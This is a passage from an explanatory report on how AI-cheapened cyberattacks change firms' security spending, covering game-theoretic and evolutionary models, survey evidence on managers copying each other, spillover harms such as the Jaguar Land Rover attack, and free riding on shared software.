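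Two things make this less reassuring. The NCSC can study only the attacks that somebody noticed, and although it said that current AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, that is little help to a firm with nobody watching its network. The tools may also improve. The NCSC said that later ones may not be so easy to detect, and on 1 December its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

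### When attackers respond to the defence

The break-even rule assumes that strong defence stops the same share of attacks however cheap they become. But attackers may respond to a defence by trying harder or giving up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. The defender in the paper is protecting an AI system, but the reasoning applies more widely.

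The defender first decides how much to spend looking for its own flaws. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for the same flaws. The chance that the attacker finds one first is

attacker's search rate ÷ (attacker's search rate + defender's search rate)

If the attacker and defender search at the same rate, the attacker wins half the time. The attacker searches faster as long as the extra gain covers the extra cost. Once the defender searches fast enough, no amount of searching is profitable for the attacker, who then stops. When attacks are cheaper or a successful attack is worth more, the defender must search faster to deter the attacker completely.

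The defender wants the lowest total of spending and expected losses, and deterring the attacker does not always achieve that. When the speed of repairs is fixed, the best choice depends on the price of extra searching. If it is expensive, the defender buys none and accepts the risk. If it is moderately priced, the defender buys some, but attacks continue. If it is cheap, the defender buys just enough to make the attacker give up.

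In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, the defender starts with a search rate of 1, a breach costs it 8 on average, and a search rate of 4 would deter the attacker, all in arbitrary units. The results below come from putting three prices into their formulas and then halving the attacker's costs.

| Price of one more unit of search | Best choice | Breach chance | Best choice if attacks cost half as much | Breach chance |
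|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No extra search | 50% | No extra search | 65% |
| 1.5 | Some extra search | 33% | No extra search | 65% |
| 0.8 | Full deterrence | 0% | Some extra search | 38% |

Cheaper attacks never lead the defender to a more ambitious regime here. The defender that was paying 1.5 stops buying extra protection, and the one that had deterred the attacker no longer finds deterrence worthwhile. The break-even rule predicts the opposite. When attacks are cheap, the attacker searches harder, so each unit of extra searching by the defender removes less risk. Spending less can therefore be the right choice even when the defender faces more danger.

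Majumdar and Chavan also let the defender pay for faster repairs, which shorten a breach and so make it less profitable. When attacks cost an eighth of their usual amount, the best plan puts all the extra money into repairs. Compared with a plan that can pay only for searching, this cuts the expected time an attacker spends inside the system from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. For a small firm, the nearest equivalent is probably a clean backup that staff have practised restoring, which is part of the cheap package.

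The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real firm. The model also assumes the attacker can clearly see how much the defender spends. A spy who studies one ministry for months may know roughly this much, but a criminal who tries the same tool on thousands of firms does not know their budgets. A single small firm is therefore less likely to deter attackers than the model implies, which again favours limiting the damage.

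### Defence that wears off

Attackers can also learn to get round a particular defence. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono splits the effect of an attacker's AI in two. It makes attacks more powerful against everyone, and it reduces the effect of whatever AI defence the target has bought. The "discount" in the title is the share of the defence's effectiveness that the attacker's adaptation takes away. The chance of a breach is

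*q* × *h* ÷ (*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × (1 + *E*))

where *q* is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, *h* is how much AI strengthens attacks, and *E* is how much the firm's AI defence is worth against the attackers it now faces. (Bono builds *E* from several other quantities.) Suppose the furniture maker's *q* is 10%, and strong defence gives it an *E* of 4, while weak defence, with no AI, gives it an *E* of zero. The extra cost is still £55,000.

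| | Breach chance, weak defence | Breach chance, strong defence | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no AI | 10% | 2.2% | £703,000 |
| AI doubles the power of attacks, defence keeps its full effect | 18.2% | 4.3% | £395,000 |
| Same, but defence keeps half its effect | 18.2% | 6.9% | £487,000 |
| Same, but defence keeps a fifth of its effect | 18.2% | 11.0% | £765,000 |

If the AI defence keeps its full effect, stronger attacks make it a much better buy. If attackers adapt and remove more than about three quarters of that effect, a firm must have more to lose to justify strong defence than it did before attackers had AI. Firms comparing products should therefore ask how often the vendor updates them against new attacks, because last year's test results may overstate how well a product works now.

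Bono also finds that defensive spending encourages attackers to adapt, because there is more defence to wear down. Even so, in the cases Bono plots, the defender's best level of spending rises as the attacker invests more, although each pound buys less. Majumdar and Chavan's defender, by contrast, may cut back when attacks get cheaper. One difference is that Bono's two sides choose at the same time, so the defender takes the attacker's effort as fixed, while Majumdar and Chavan's defender knows that its own spending will change that effort. Neither model is based on real data, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt any general rule about how spending should change with the threat.

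A defender could use AI to attack its own systems and fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone else finds them. Bono expects this to shrink the discount but not remove it, because an attacker can change methods faster than a defender can safely install fixes.

The size of the organisation also matters. In Bono's model, an organisation with many systems has less attention for each one, unless a warning from one system helps it spot trouble in the others. Suppose that for a firm with one system, a unit of attacking AI has half as much effect on the chance of a breach as a unit of defending AI. For a firm with ten systems and the same capacity to handle warnings, the attacker's unit has five times the effect of the defender's if the systems share nothing. If each system gets half the value of the others' warnings, the ratio drops to about 0.9, and with full sharing it returns to a half. A large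 company that buys ten separate AI tools may therefore get much less protection than it paid for, a problem that a small business with one computer doesn't face.

### Will defenders win in the long run?

Some researchers expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, which would make the present danger temporary. Murphy and Stone trace one argument for this to a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. A fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws. If both sides search only a little, the attacker will probably find a flaw that the defender has missed, but if both search very hard, the defender can find nearly all of them first.

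Suppose a program has 20 flaws, each side has the same probability of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If that probability is 5%, the attacker has a 62% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. At a probability of 50%, the attacker's chance rises to almost 100%. It then falls to 85% at a probability of 90%, and to 18% at 99%. AI that makes searching cheaper for both sides would therefore favour attackers first and defenders later, as the National Academies expects.

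Real software keeps changing, and some fixes introduce new flaws. Lohn expects AI to bring more products to defend, and more complicated ones, though it may also help developers design products with fewer flaws. The NCSC's annual review concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can watch and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It added that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment, Martin reports. The British government's experience supports both points. A trial of advanced AI on its networks, planned to last four weeks, grew into a larger project that found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

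Bono cites a 2025 paper by Chad Heitzenrater of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as arguing that AI may reduce the attacker's advantage under the right conditions. In Bono's own model, those conditions are that attackers adapt slowly and that defenders are good at connecting warnings from different systems. Firms with weak defence are unlikely to meet the second condition.

Murphy and Stone's reply to all such arguments is that an advantage for defenders helps only those who invest. In the program with 20 flaws, if AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 99% while a defender who hasn't invested stays at 5%, the attacker is virtually certain to find one that the defender missed.

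They also doubt that faster fixes will help trailing-edge firms much, because the delay is usually in installing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers a deadline before it publishes a flaw, and it says they fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported in time. AI could help with installation by keeping a list of every machine and program a firm has, which would probably have revealed the forgotten server that exposed Equifax. But this is another tool that the firm has to pay for and integrate with its systems.

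The reply is too strong for some products, as Murphy and Stone partly accept. When a software maker uses AI to remove flaws before release, every customer gets a safer program, including those who spend nothing on security. Phones and cloud email services that update themselves need no decision from the customer. The reply does hold for software that a firm wrote itself, machines whose maker has gone out of business, and updates that somebody has to install. A factory with twenty-year-old control systems would probably have to pay to share in any long-run advantage.

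## When does weak defence spread through a whole population of defenders?

Every calculation so far covers a single defender. But firms watch what other firms do, and attackers respond to how well protected their targets are in general, so the right package for one firm can depend on what many others have bought. Evolutionary games, in which players copy whoever does better, can be used to study this. Biologists developed such games in the 1970s to explain how behaviour spreads among animals when successful ones leave more offspring. When the players are firms, managers don't have to work out a break-even loss, because they only need to notice that another firm is doing better and copy it.

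### Defending or doing nothing

In a simple version of the game, by Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, defenders either defend or do nothing, and attackers either attack or stay away. In each population, a choice that earns more than the average becomes more common. The researchers looked for stable states, to which the populations return after a small disturbance. A state in which everybody attacks and nobody defends is stable if attacks are profitable and

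cost of defence > chance that defence works × (benefit of staying safe + loss from a breach)

This is the break-even rule again, for a firm that is certain to be attacked and would otherwise have no protection.

Bashir and colleagues then drew 100,000 sets of costs and benefits at random. In the most common stable state, at 39.8%, everybody defends and everybody attacks. Defence without attacks came next, followed by attacks without defence, which became rare once defence worked more than half the time. A state with neither was never stable, because the researchers always set each side's benefit above its cost. When they added a modest expected fine for attackers, defence without attacks became the most common outcome.

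Most real firms have at least antivirus software, so few are choosing between defending and doing nothing. To explain why firms stay with cheap defence, a model must let defenders choose between two kinds of protection.

### Two packages and two populations

That choice is the main addition in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir and colleagues, *Chaos, Solitons and Fractals*, July 2026). The model has 100 attackers, who each attack or stay away, and 100 defenders, who each have strong or weak defence. It starts without committed defenders or subsidies, which the paper adds later.

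An attacker's average payoff is the chance of success multiplied by the takings, minus the cost of the attempt. In the main example, 18% of attacks on strong defence succeed. Each success brings in 1.90 and each attempt costs 0.85, so attackers lose 0.508 per attempt on average. Against weak defence, 25% of attacks succeed. Each success brings in 1.60 and each attempt costs only 0.10, so attackers gain 0.30 on average.

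| Situation | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence, attacks | −0.508 | 0.165 |
| Strong defence, no attacks | 0 | 0.34 |
| Weak defence, attacks | 0.30 | 0.188 |
| Weak defence, no attacks | 0 | 0.35 |

Attackers do best when they attack weak defenders and leave strong ones alone. Defenders do slightly better with weak defence, by 0.022 when attacked and 0.010 when not. So weak defence gradually spreads among defenders, and attacks continue.

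All the defenders would be better off if they switched to strong defence together. Attackers would give up and each defender would earn 0.34, compared with 0.188 when everyone has weak defence and the attacks continue. Attackers in the model meet defenders at random, so attacking stops being profitable once 38 of the 100 defenders have strong defence. But a defender that switches alone pays for the stronger package and is still attacked. If 38 others have already switched, it does better to keep weak defence, because the attacks have stopped anyway. Bashir and colleagues leave out any harm that spreads from one breached firm to another, so this problem arises purely from the way attackers respond to defenders as a group.

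### How copying spreads a package

The populations change through many small steps:

1. A player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen player of the same kind, so defenders copy only defenders and attackers copy only attackers.
2. The player switches to the other's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference between their payoffs.
3. Very rarely, a player tries a different strategy without copying anyone.

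The probability in the second step is

chance of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × *d*))

where *d* is how much more the other player earns and *β* is how strongly players respond to the difference. If *β* is 0, copying is a coin toss, and if it is very large, players always copy whoever earns more. Suppose *β* is 1. An attacker that faces strong defenders and compares itself with one that stays away will copy it 62% of the time, since staying away saves 0.508. A strong defender under attack that compares itself with a weak one will copy it only 50.6% of the time, because the gain is 0.022.

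Even a bias of half a percentage point matters when players repeat the comparison thousands of times. Suppose everybody in a population of 100 behaves alike, and then one player tries something else. The chance that its strategy eventually takes over the whole population is

chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−*β* × *d*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−100 × *β* × *d*))

A newcomer with the same payoff as everyone else has a 1% chance of its strategy spreading to the whole population, because each of the 100 players is equally likely to be the one everybody ends up copying. The formula is simple because a defender's payoff depends only on what the attackers are doing at the time, so *d* stays the same as the new strategy spreads. With *β* equal to 1, the main example gives these chances.

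| Everyone else | Newcomer | Newcomer's advantage | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence, attacks | Attacker that stays away | +0.508 | 40% |
| Strong defence, attacks | Weak defender | +0.022 | 2.5% |
| Strong defence, no attacks | Weak defender | +0.010 | 1.6% |
| Strong defence, no attacks | Attacker | −0.508 | almost 0% |
| Weak defence, no attacks | Attacker | +0.300 | 26% |
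| Weak defence, no attacks | Strong defender | −0.010 | 0.6% |
| Weak defence, attacks | Strong defender | −0.022 | 0.3% |
| Weak defence, attacks | Attacker that stays away | −0.300 | almost 0% |

Two of the four situations end quickly, because attackers soon give up on a population with strong defence and soon return to one with weak defence. The other two last much longer. Strong defence without attacks lasts until weak defence spreads through the population, which has a 1.6% chance of happening each time a defender tries weak defence. Weak defence with attacks lasts until strong defence spreads, which is about a sixth as likely each time a defender tries it.

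Over a long run of these moves with *β* at 1, the populations spend 84% of the time with weak defence and attacks, 14% with strong defence and no attacks, and about 1% in each of the other two situations. Bashir and colleagues call weak defence dominant in this sense.

The result is much less clear when players respond weakly to differences in payoff. With *β* at 0.1, a value the paper often uses, the shares are 42% for weak defence with attacks, 40% for strong defence without them, 12% for weak defence without attacks and 6% for strong defence with them. Defenders therefore choose strong defence 46% of the time. Nobody has measured *β* for real firms, so the model cannot show whether weak defence should win by a large or small margin.

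### Why only four situations

The paper covers only populations in which all defenders have the same defence package and all attackers behave alike, whereas real populations mix strong and weak defenders. This simplification works if new strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives.

*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives a rule for how rarely players must try something new for a population to stay uniform most of the time. In a population of *N* players, a player should do so less than once in *N* × ln *N* updates, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 players, that is about once in 460 updates, or 0.2% of the time. In the paper's simulations, populations were uniform 98% of the time when the rate was 0.01%. Firms probably try new security products far more often than that, so they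 would remain a mixture. A share such as 84% is therefore not a forecast that 84% of firms will have weak defence.

Experiments also matter because players who only imitate cannot adopt a strategy that nobody uses. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) makes this point while working out the theory for two populations of different kinds. If no village bakery has tried strong defence, it may never spread among them, however much they would benefit.

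### How firm is the result?

Weak defence comes out ahead in the main example by such small margins that modest changes to the numbers can reverse the outcome. Bashir and colleagues do not report the shares below, which come from putting altered numbers into the paper's formulas with *β* at 1. The shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Change to the main example | Weak, attacks | Weak, no attacks | Strong, attacks | Strong, no attacks |
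|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Strong defence costs 0.39 instead of 0.41 | 38% | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| Strong defence costs 0.38 | 17% | 1% | 1% | 82% |
| A breach costs weak defenders 0.22, as it does strong ones | 50% | 3% | 2% | 46% |
| Strong defence stops every attack | 9% | 5% | 2% | 84% |

Cutting the cost of strong defence by about 5%, from 0.41 to just below 0.388, makes it the better choice whether or not attackers strike. At 0.38, the populations spend almost as much time with strong defence and no attacks as they spent with weak defence and attacks at 0.41.

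Between 0.388 and 0.40, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Strong defence is better when there are no attacks and weak defence is better under attack, so a safe population and an insecure one both tend to stay as they are. This is the clearest trap in the model, because a population that starts with weak defence can keep it for a long time even though the safe state is also stable.

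Whether weak defence spreads also depends on the losses from a breach. If weak and strong defenders lose the same amount in a breach, strong defence is better under attack and weak defence is better without attacks, so the populations of attackers and defenders cycle. Attacks push defenders towards strong defence, which drives the attackers away. Defenders then save money by returning to weak defence, which brings the attackers back. In the long run, defenders use strong defence a little less than half the time.

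Better technology doesn't end the cycle. Even if strong defence stopped every attack, defenders would drift back to weak defence whenever attackers stayed away, because strong defence would then bring no extra benefit. Weak defence would still prevail about 14% of the time. A lower price for strong defence can end the cycle, because it saves defenders money even when there are no attacks.

### Where the close race comes from

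Another assumption may make the contest between strong and weak defence look closer than it is. Bashir and colleagues give strong defenders a larger benefit than weak ones from keeping up their defence, 0.75 against 0.55, and a defender receives the full benefit when nobody attacks. They justify the difference by saying that better tools can deter attacks and reduce losses. But the model already includes deterrence through the attackers' choices, and fewer breaches through the probability that the defence holds, so the larger benefit partly counts the same advantages twice.

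A single firm choosing between packages has the same business to protect either way. If the benefit of staying safe and the loss from a breach are the same for both packages, strong defence is better under attack only if

(extra share of attacks it stops) × (benefit + loss) > extra cost

which is the break-even rule once more. In the main example strong defence stops seven percentage points more attacks and costs 0.21 more, so benefit and loss together would have to exceed 3. The strong defender's add up to only 0.97. With those values for both packages, weak defence earns 0.31 under attack and strong defence 0.165, and without attacks the gap is even wider. Removing the double credit therefore supports the paper's conclusion that weak defence spreads, and by a much larger margin.

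But seven percentage points is a small improvement for an expensive AI system and the staff to run it. The furniture maker's strong defence stopped 90% of attacks and its weak defence 50%. With those figures, and a benefit of 0.75 and a loss of 0.22 for both packages, strong defence has a higher payoff than weak defence under attack (0.243 against 0.065) and a lower one without attacks (0.34 against 0.55). The populations then circle again, and with *β* at 1 they spend 40% of the time with weak defence and attacks, 34% with strong defence and no attacks, and 13% in each of the other situations.

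This version is probably the most realistic, because strong defence stops more attacks but costs more in quiet years. Defenders invest after a run of attacks and cut back when the danger seems to have passed, so the population doesn't settle permanently on either weak or strong defence.

### Ten thousand random games

Bashir and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of numbers at random to check that their findings did not depend on one set. Every set kept certain orderings, such as strong defence costing more and working better than weak defence, and a breach costing strong defenders more than weak ones. The results below are for no committed defenders and *β* at 1.

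| Outcome without intervention | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Time with strong defence | 58% | 40 points |
| Time with attacks | 39% | 8 points |
| Rate of successful attacks | 0.134 | 0.124 |

The rate of successful attacks is the share of time with attacks, weighted by the chance that each package fails to stop them. It was 0.212 in the main example with the same *β*, more than 50% above the average.

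Strong defence was therefore more common on average, even with nobody's help. But the 58% average does not describe a typical random population, because the standard deviation was 40 points. It would have been about 29 points if the games had been spread evenly between no strong defence and nothing but strong defence, so many games must have ended near one extreme or the other, with strong defence either taking over almost completely or almost vanishing.

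The random games therefore show that weak defence can take over a population, but not that it usually does. The 58% is an average over made-up numbers, not an estimate for real firms, and drawing the costs from a different range would change it.

Bashir and colleagues also kept only the games in which attackers gain less from attacking a strong defender than a weak one. This condition is reasonable for most thieves, but it excludes cases in which the best-protected organisations are also the most tempting targets, as a bank might be. Strong defence deters attackers less in those cases, so excluding them probably lowers the rate of successful attacks in the results.

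Elsewhere in the paper, Bashir and colleagues varied one number at a time and found that the state with strong defence and no attacks became more common if strong defence was cheap or very effective, but never dominated. The claim that it never dominates doesn't hold for their main example. Under their own formulas, if strong defence costs 0.30 and everything else in that example stays the same, the populations spend more than 99% of their time in that state. The one-at-a-time tests may have started from different numbers, which could explain the difference.

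The share of time with attacks also varies oddly little across the random games. In the main example, attackers are active 85% of the time, nearly six standard deviations above the random games' average. Either the main example is an extreme case or the two calculations differ in some other way. Both are reasons not to treat the main example as typical.

### Do firms copy the ones that do better?

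Everything above depends on defenders comparing payoffs. Bashir and colleagues use average payoffs, which include the expected loss from attacks. But a manager can see only what has happened to another firm so far, and most firms have no breach in most years.

Comparing results with other firms could mislead the dental chain's owner. If a breach would cost the chain $10 million, strong defence costs an average of $250,000 a year, including breach losses, against $420,000 for weak defence. But suppose the owner compares two similar chains after one year, one with strong defence and one with weak. The strongly defended chain will look better only if the other has had a breach and it has not, which happens about 4% of the time. In the remaining 96%, the weakly defended chain appears to have saved $130,000. After five years, it still looks better about 82% of the time. If firms copied whoever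 seemed to be doing better, weak defence could spread even among firms for which it was the wrong choice.

Managers may copy each other because the returns on security are hard to calculate, and because a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else can share the blame. Shao, Siponen and Pahnila proposed this in *To Calculate or To Follow Others* (2019) and tested it by sending questionnaires to security managers at 1,042 Finnish companies and analysing 106 replies. They found that a manager's reputation, and the strength of the public information in favour of an investment, led managers to set aside their own judgement. Following others and legal requirements were both associated with more investment.

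About half of the organisations that gave their size had 1,000 or more employees, and only a tenth of those contacted replied, so the survey is weak evidence about small firms. It also recorded what managers said about their decisions, not what their companies bought. Still, it is some evidence that managers copy each other, though for different reasons from those in the model.

If managers copy what is common to avoid blame, whichever package is already in the majority has an advantage, even if it has a lower payoff. Weak defence could then persist after strong defence had become cheap enough to be worth buying. The same habit would protect strong defence once most firms had it, because a manager who dropped it and then suffered a breach would have nobody to share the blame with. Weak defence might therefore stop spreading in industries where strong defence is the norm.

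### When firms deal mainly with their neighbours

In the models so far, every attacker is equally likely to meet every defender, and each firm is equally likely to copy any other. Real firms deal mostly with certain suppliers, customers and competitors. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, put 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, where each dealt with and copied only its four nearest neighbours. They compared the results with a population of 100 in which everybody dealt with everybody. The July 2026 study returned to the simpler choice between defending and doing nothing, and gave every player both roles, so each could attack others, defend itself, do both or do neither.

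On the grid, players who defended themselves and attacked nobody formed clusters. Nobody attacked inside a cluster, so its members did well, and the cluster grew as players on the edge copied them. In one set of simulations, two neighbours of this kind earned 0.25 each from an interaction, while two neighbours who attacked and didn't defend lost 0.35 each. Attackers survived only along the clusters' borders.

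This kind of secure behaviour prevailed over a wider range of costs on the grid than in the fully mixed population, and the change from insecure to secure was much sharper. Whether an attack on a defended player pays did not change. It stops paying when

chance that defence works > 1 − (cost of an attack ÷ gain from a success)

For example, if an attack costs 0.4 and a success brings in 0.7, defence has to work more than 43% of the time. Neighbourhoods affect how readily the population settles into the secure state, but they don't change this threshold.

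The comparison has a weakness, because the grid held a hundred times as many players as the mixed population, and luck matters more in small populations. In a mixed population of 100, a strategy that earns 0.01 more than its rival is only 1.1 times as likely to replace the rival as to be replaced by it, according to the takeover formula with *β* at 0.1, as in this study. In a mixed population of 10,000, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The grid simulations also ran for far longer, with about 30,000 updates per player against about 300. Some of the sharpness that Bashir and colleagues attribute to neighbourhoods may therefore come from the grid's larger population and longer runs, and a mixed population of 10,000 would have been a fairer test.

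The grid also models crime poorly. A criminal on it can become a peaceful defender by copying a neighbouring firm, and can attack only four neighbours, whereas criminal groups like Akira search the whole internet for vulnerable devices. Copying among neighbours is more realistic for defenders, since a clinic probably learns about security from other clinics and its own suppliers. Bashir and colleagues plan to test other network shapes, including ones in which a few players have many connections, as cloud providers do.

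### Attackers who never learn

Attackers in the 2026 model can stop attacking, but they cannot improve their attacks. Bashir and colleagues list this as a limitation because real attackers learn, coordinate and change their methods. If attackers learned to get round strong defence, as they do in Bono's work, its advantage would shrink and the cheap package would spread more easily.

AI could make attacks so cheap that they never stop. In the main example attackers leave strong defenders alone because an attempt costs 0.85, but below about 0.34 attacking them would be profitable too. The quiet years in which defenders save money by cutting back would disappear, so only the payoffs under attack would matter. In the main example weak defence would then prevail about 90% of the time. But if a breach cost weak defenders as much as strong ones, strong defence would prevail about 69% of the time,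 against 48% when attackers sometimes give up. Constant attacks can therefore make strong defence more common, though everybody is worse off than in the quiet years.

All defenders in the model also have the same costs, losses and chance of being attacked. But a bank and a firm of six accountants have very different break-even losses, and a market in which the bank buys strong defence and the accountants don't may be working well. A single population with one set of payoffs can only move towards strong defence or towards weak defence, so the model cannot distinguish a market stuck with too little defence from one in which most firms have little to lose. Bashir and colleagues suggest giving defenders different resources in future work.

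### Numbers without firms behind them

None of the payoffs in these models comes from real firms' accounts. Bashir and colleagues compared their 2025 model with published data on attacks between 2014 and 2020 and found similar patterns, such as fewer successful attacks on organisations with better prevention. But many other models would predict that too, and the comparison did not test whether firms copy each other or how fast. They said that data were scarce and their game covered only one attacker facing one defender.

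A proper test would follow the same firms for several years and record which package each had, what it lost and which other firms its managers watched. None of the large surveys of security spending does this. The closest evidence comes from the OECD, whose figure for firms that use AI for security rose from about 4.3% in 2024 to 5.3% in 2025. If real firms behaved like the defenders in the main example, strong defence should be dying out, not spreading. But the rise covers only one year, AI was also getting much cheaper during that year, and the OECD's broad definition of AI use may include firms with weak defence.

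## Why might the market supply too little defence?

In the models in the last section, attackers respond to how well a whole population defends itself, but each breach harms only the firm that suffers it. Real breaches also hurt customers, suppliers and other firms that share a network or program with the victim. If every defender counts only its own losses, there can be underprovision, meaning less defence than would be best for all affected parties together.

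Strong defence would cost the dental chain an extra $130,000 a year and lower its yearly chance of a breach by three percentage points. A breach would cost the chain $1 million, so that reduction is worth only $30,000 a year to it. Suppose a breach would also cost its patients and suppliers $4 million. Strong defence would then save the chain, its patients and its suppliers a combined $150,000 a year on average, which is more than it costs. But the chain would still be $100,000 a year worse off, so it would turn strong defence down.

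A defender buys too little only when the break-even loss, $4.3 million here, lies between its own loss and the total loss, including harm to others. If the chain had $10 million of its own to lose, it would buy strong defence anyway. If the harm to others were only $1 million, strong defence would not be worth its price even counting everyone's losses.

### Harm that falls on customers and suppliers

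Security often fails because the organisation that could prevent a breach is not the one that bears the loss. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

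This evidence comes from real losses, but it covers only a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways. It also shows that a firm can be poorly defended even if it spends enough on defence. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) attributes the British banks' record to the behaviour of their staff, who knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. A firm that does not bear the losses might therefore buy strong defence and run it badly.

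The economist Hal Varian gave another example in 2000. Criminals were taking over large numbers of ordinary computers and using them together to flood a company's website with traffic. Anderson, citing Varian, notes that a computer's owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect it, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Ransomware has since put more of the cost back on careless owners, but the problem remains where an intruder uses a firm's systems only to attack others, for example by sending false invoices from its email.

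### The Jaguar Land Rover attack

The clearest figures for harm to others come from an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025. JLR shut down its computer systems and stopped making cars for about five weeks. Suppliers faced cancelled or delayed orders, and dealers could use JLR's systems only intermittently. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit group that grades major cyber events, estimated that the attack cost Britain £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

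JLR would bear over half of that cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. Others therefore bore up to about £950 million, an average of at most about £190,000 each. Taxpayers also took on some risk, because the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers, as Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reported.

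Suppose the attack on JLR cost Britain £1.9 billion, of which JLR bore £1 billion, and better defence would have cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. That defence would be worth £10 million a year to JLR and £19 million to the country. If it cost £15 million a year, JLR would have reason to reject it, although Britain would gain.

The £1.9 billion is a modelled estimate that the Cyber Monitoring Centre published in October 2025, before JLR had fully recovered. The Centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and said the result depended heavily on when production returned to normal. Retail Systems cites analysts who put losses at around £50 million a week during the shutdown, which comes to only about £250 million over five weeks but leaves out the slow restart. Even if the true total was much lower than £1.9 billion, a large part of the harm probably fell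 outside JLR, because suppliers lose sales when a car factory stops buying parts.

The figures do not show that JLR spent too little on defence. A company with £1 billion at stake already has a strong reason to protect itself, and nobody has shown how much a bigger budget would have lowered the risk. The suppliers lost orders without anyone breaking into their systems, so their own defences made no difference and only JLR could have prevented their losses.

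The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that a loose group of cybercriminals at first took credit for the attack, but investigators now see Russian involvement. An attacker that wants to damage a country's economy would have reason to target companies whose failure hurts many others. Such companies could then attract attackers because of the harm to others that they don't count when deciding how much to spend on defence.

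### Leaving the work to others

Firms also share things that need defending. Thousands of them may depend on the same free program, and a flaw that one of them finds and reports can lead to a fix for all of them. Each firm then has a reason to let somebody else pay for the search, which economists call free riding. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that the damage this does depends on how individual efforts combine:

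- In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of what everyone does. Many firms testing the same program come close to this.
- In the best-shot case, only the greatest effort counts. One very thorough search can make all the others unnecessary.
- In the weakest-link case, only the smallest effort counts. An attacker may be able to enter a shared network through its least protected member.

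Suppose ten firms depend on the same free program, and each would lose £400,000 if an attacker exploited a flaw in it. The chance of that this year is 50%. Spending on finding and fixing flaws reduces the chance at the same rate as in the earlier examples, so £100,000 halves it.

A firm on its own would spend £41,400 and reduce the chance to 35%. Ten firms whose protection depends on their total effort would still spend only £41,400 between them, because the next pound would save any single firm less than a pound, even though it would save the ten together much more. The best total for the group is £347,200, which would reduce the chance to 11% and the group's yearly cost, including expected losses, from about £1.46 million to £794,000. A hundred such firms would still spend £41,400 between them, while the best total would rise to about £1.3 million.

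The shortfall is much smaller when one member has far more to lose than the others. If one of the ten firms has £10 million at stake, it spends £607,100 to protect itself and the other nine spend nothing. The best total is then about £725,000, so the group gets most of the protection it needs. Large technology companies may pay to find flaws in software that everybody uses partly for this reason, and the small firms that free ride on them do little harm.

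Varian's best-shot case has the same outcome as total effort, with one firm doing all the work. In the weakest-link case, by contrast, safety depends on whoever spends least. If the ten firms are identical, each wants to spend £41,400 as long as the others do, which is also the best amount for the group. No firm can free ride, because the group's protection can't exceed what that firm provides.

But no spending at all is also a stable outcome, because if one firm spends nothing, the others gain nothing by spending. This happens if one of the ten has only £200,000 at stake, since its best choice is to spend nothing. The ten firms would do best as a group if each spent £37,800. That firm would be about £10,400 a year worse off, but each of the others would gain about £17,100, so they could easily compensate it.

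Varian also considers firms that choose one after another. In the weakest-link case this helps, because the first firm knows that the next will match its level of defence, and the group reaches the safest of its stable outcomes. In the total-effort case it can do harm, because the first firm may spend nothing on defence and leave the spending to a firm that cares less about safety. The shared system then ends up no safer than when all firms choose at once, and sometimes less safe.

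AI may affect the finding and fixing of software flaws differently. Finding flaws in shared software is mostly a total-effort or best-shot task, and cheap AI lets one well-funded searcher help everybody a great deal. Installing the fixes is closer to a weakest-link task wherever firms share a network. Varian's results are mathematical, and the paper does not compare them with real spending, so they can help identify where defence falls short but not by how much.

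### Infection through partners

A careful firm can still suffer a breach through a careless partner. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with the example of airline luggage. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes.

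Suppose two firms have linked their computer systems. A breach would cost either firm £1 million. Without defence, a firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach each year. If its partner has no defence, there is also a 30% chance that an intruder gets in through the partner. Defence costs £170,000 a year and stops all direct breaches, but not intruders who come through the partner. A second breach in the same year does no further damage. The table gives each firm's yearly cost, including expected losses.

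| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
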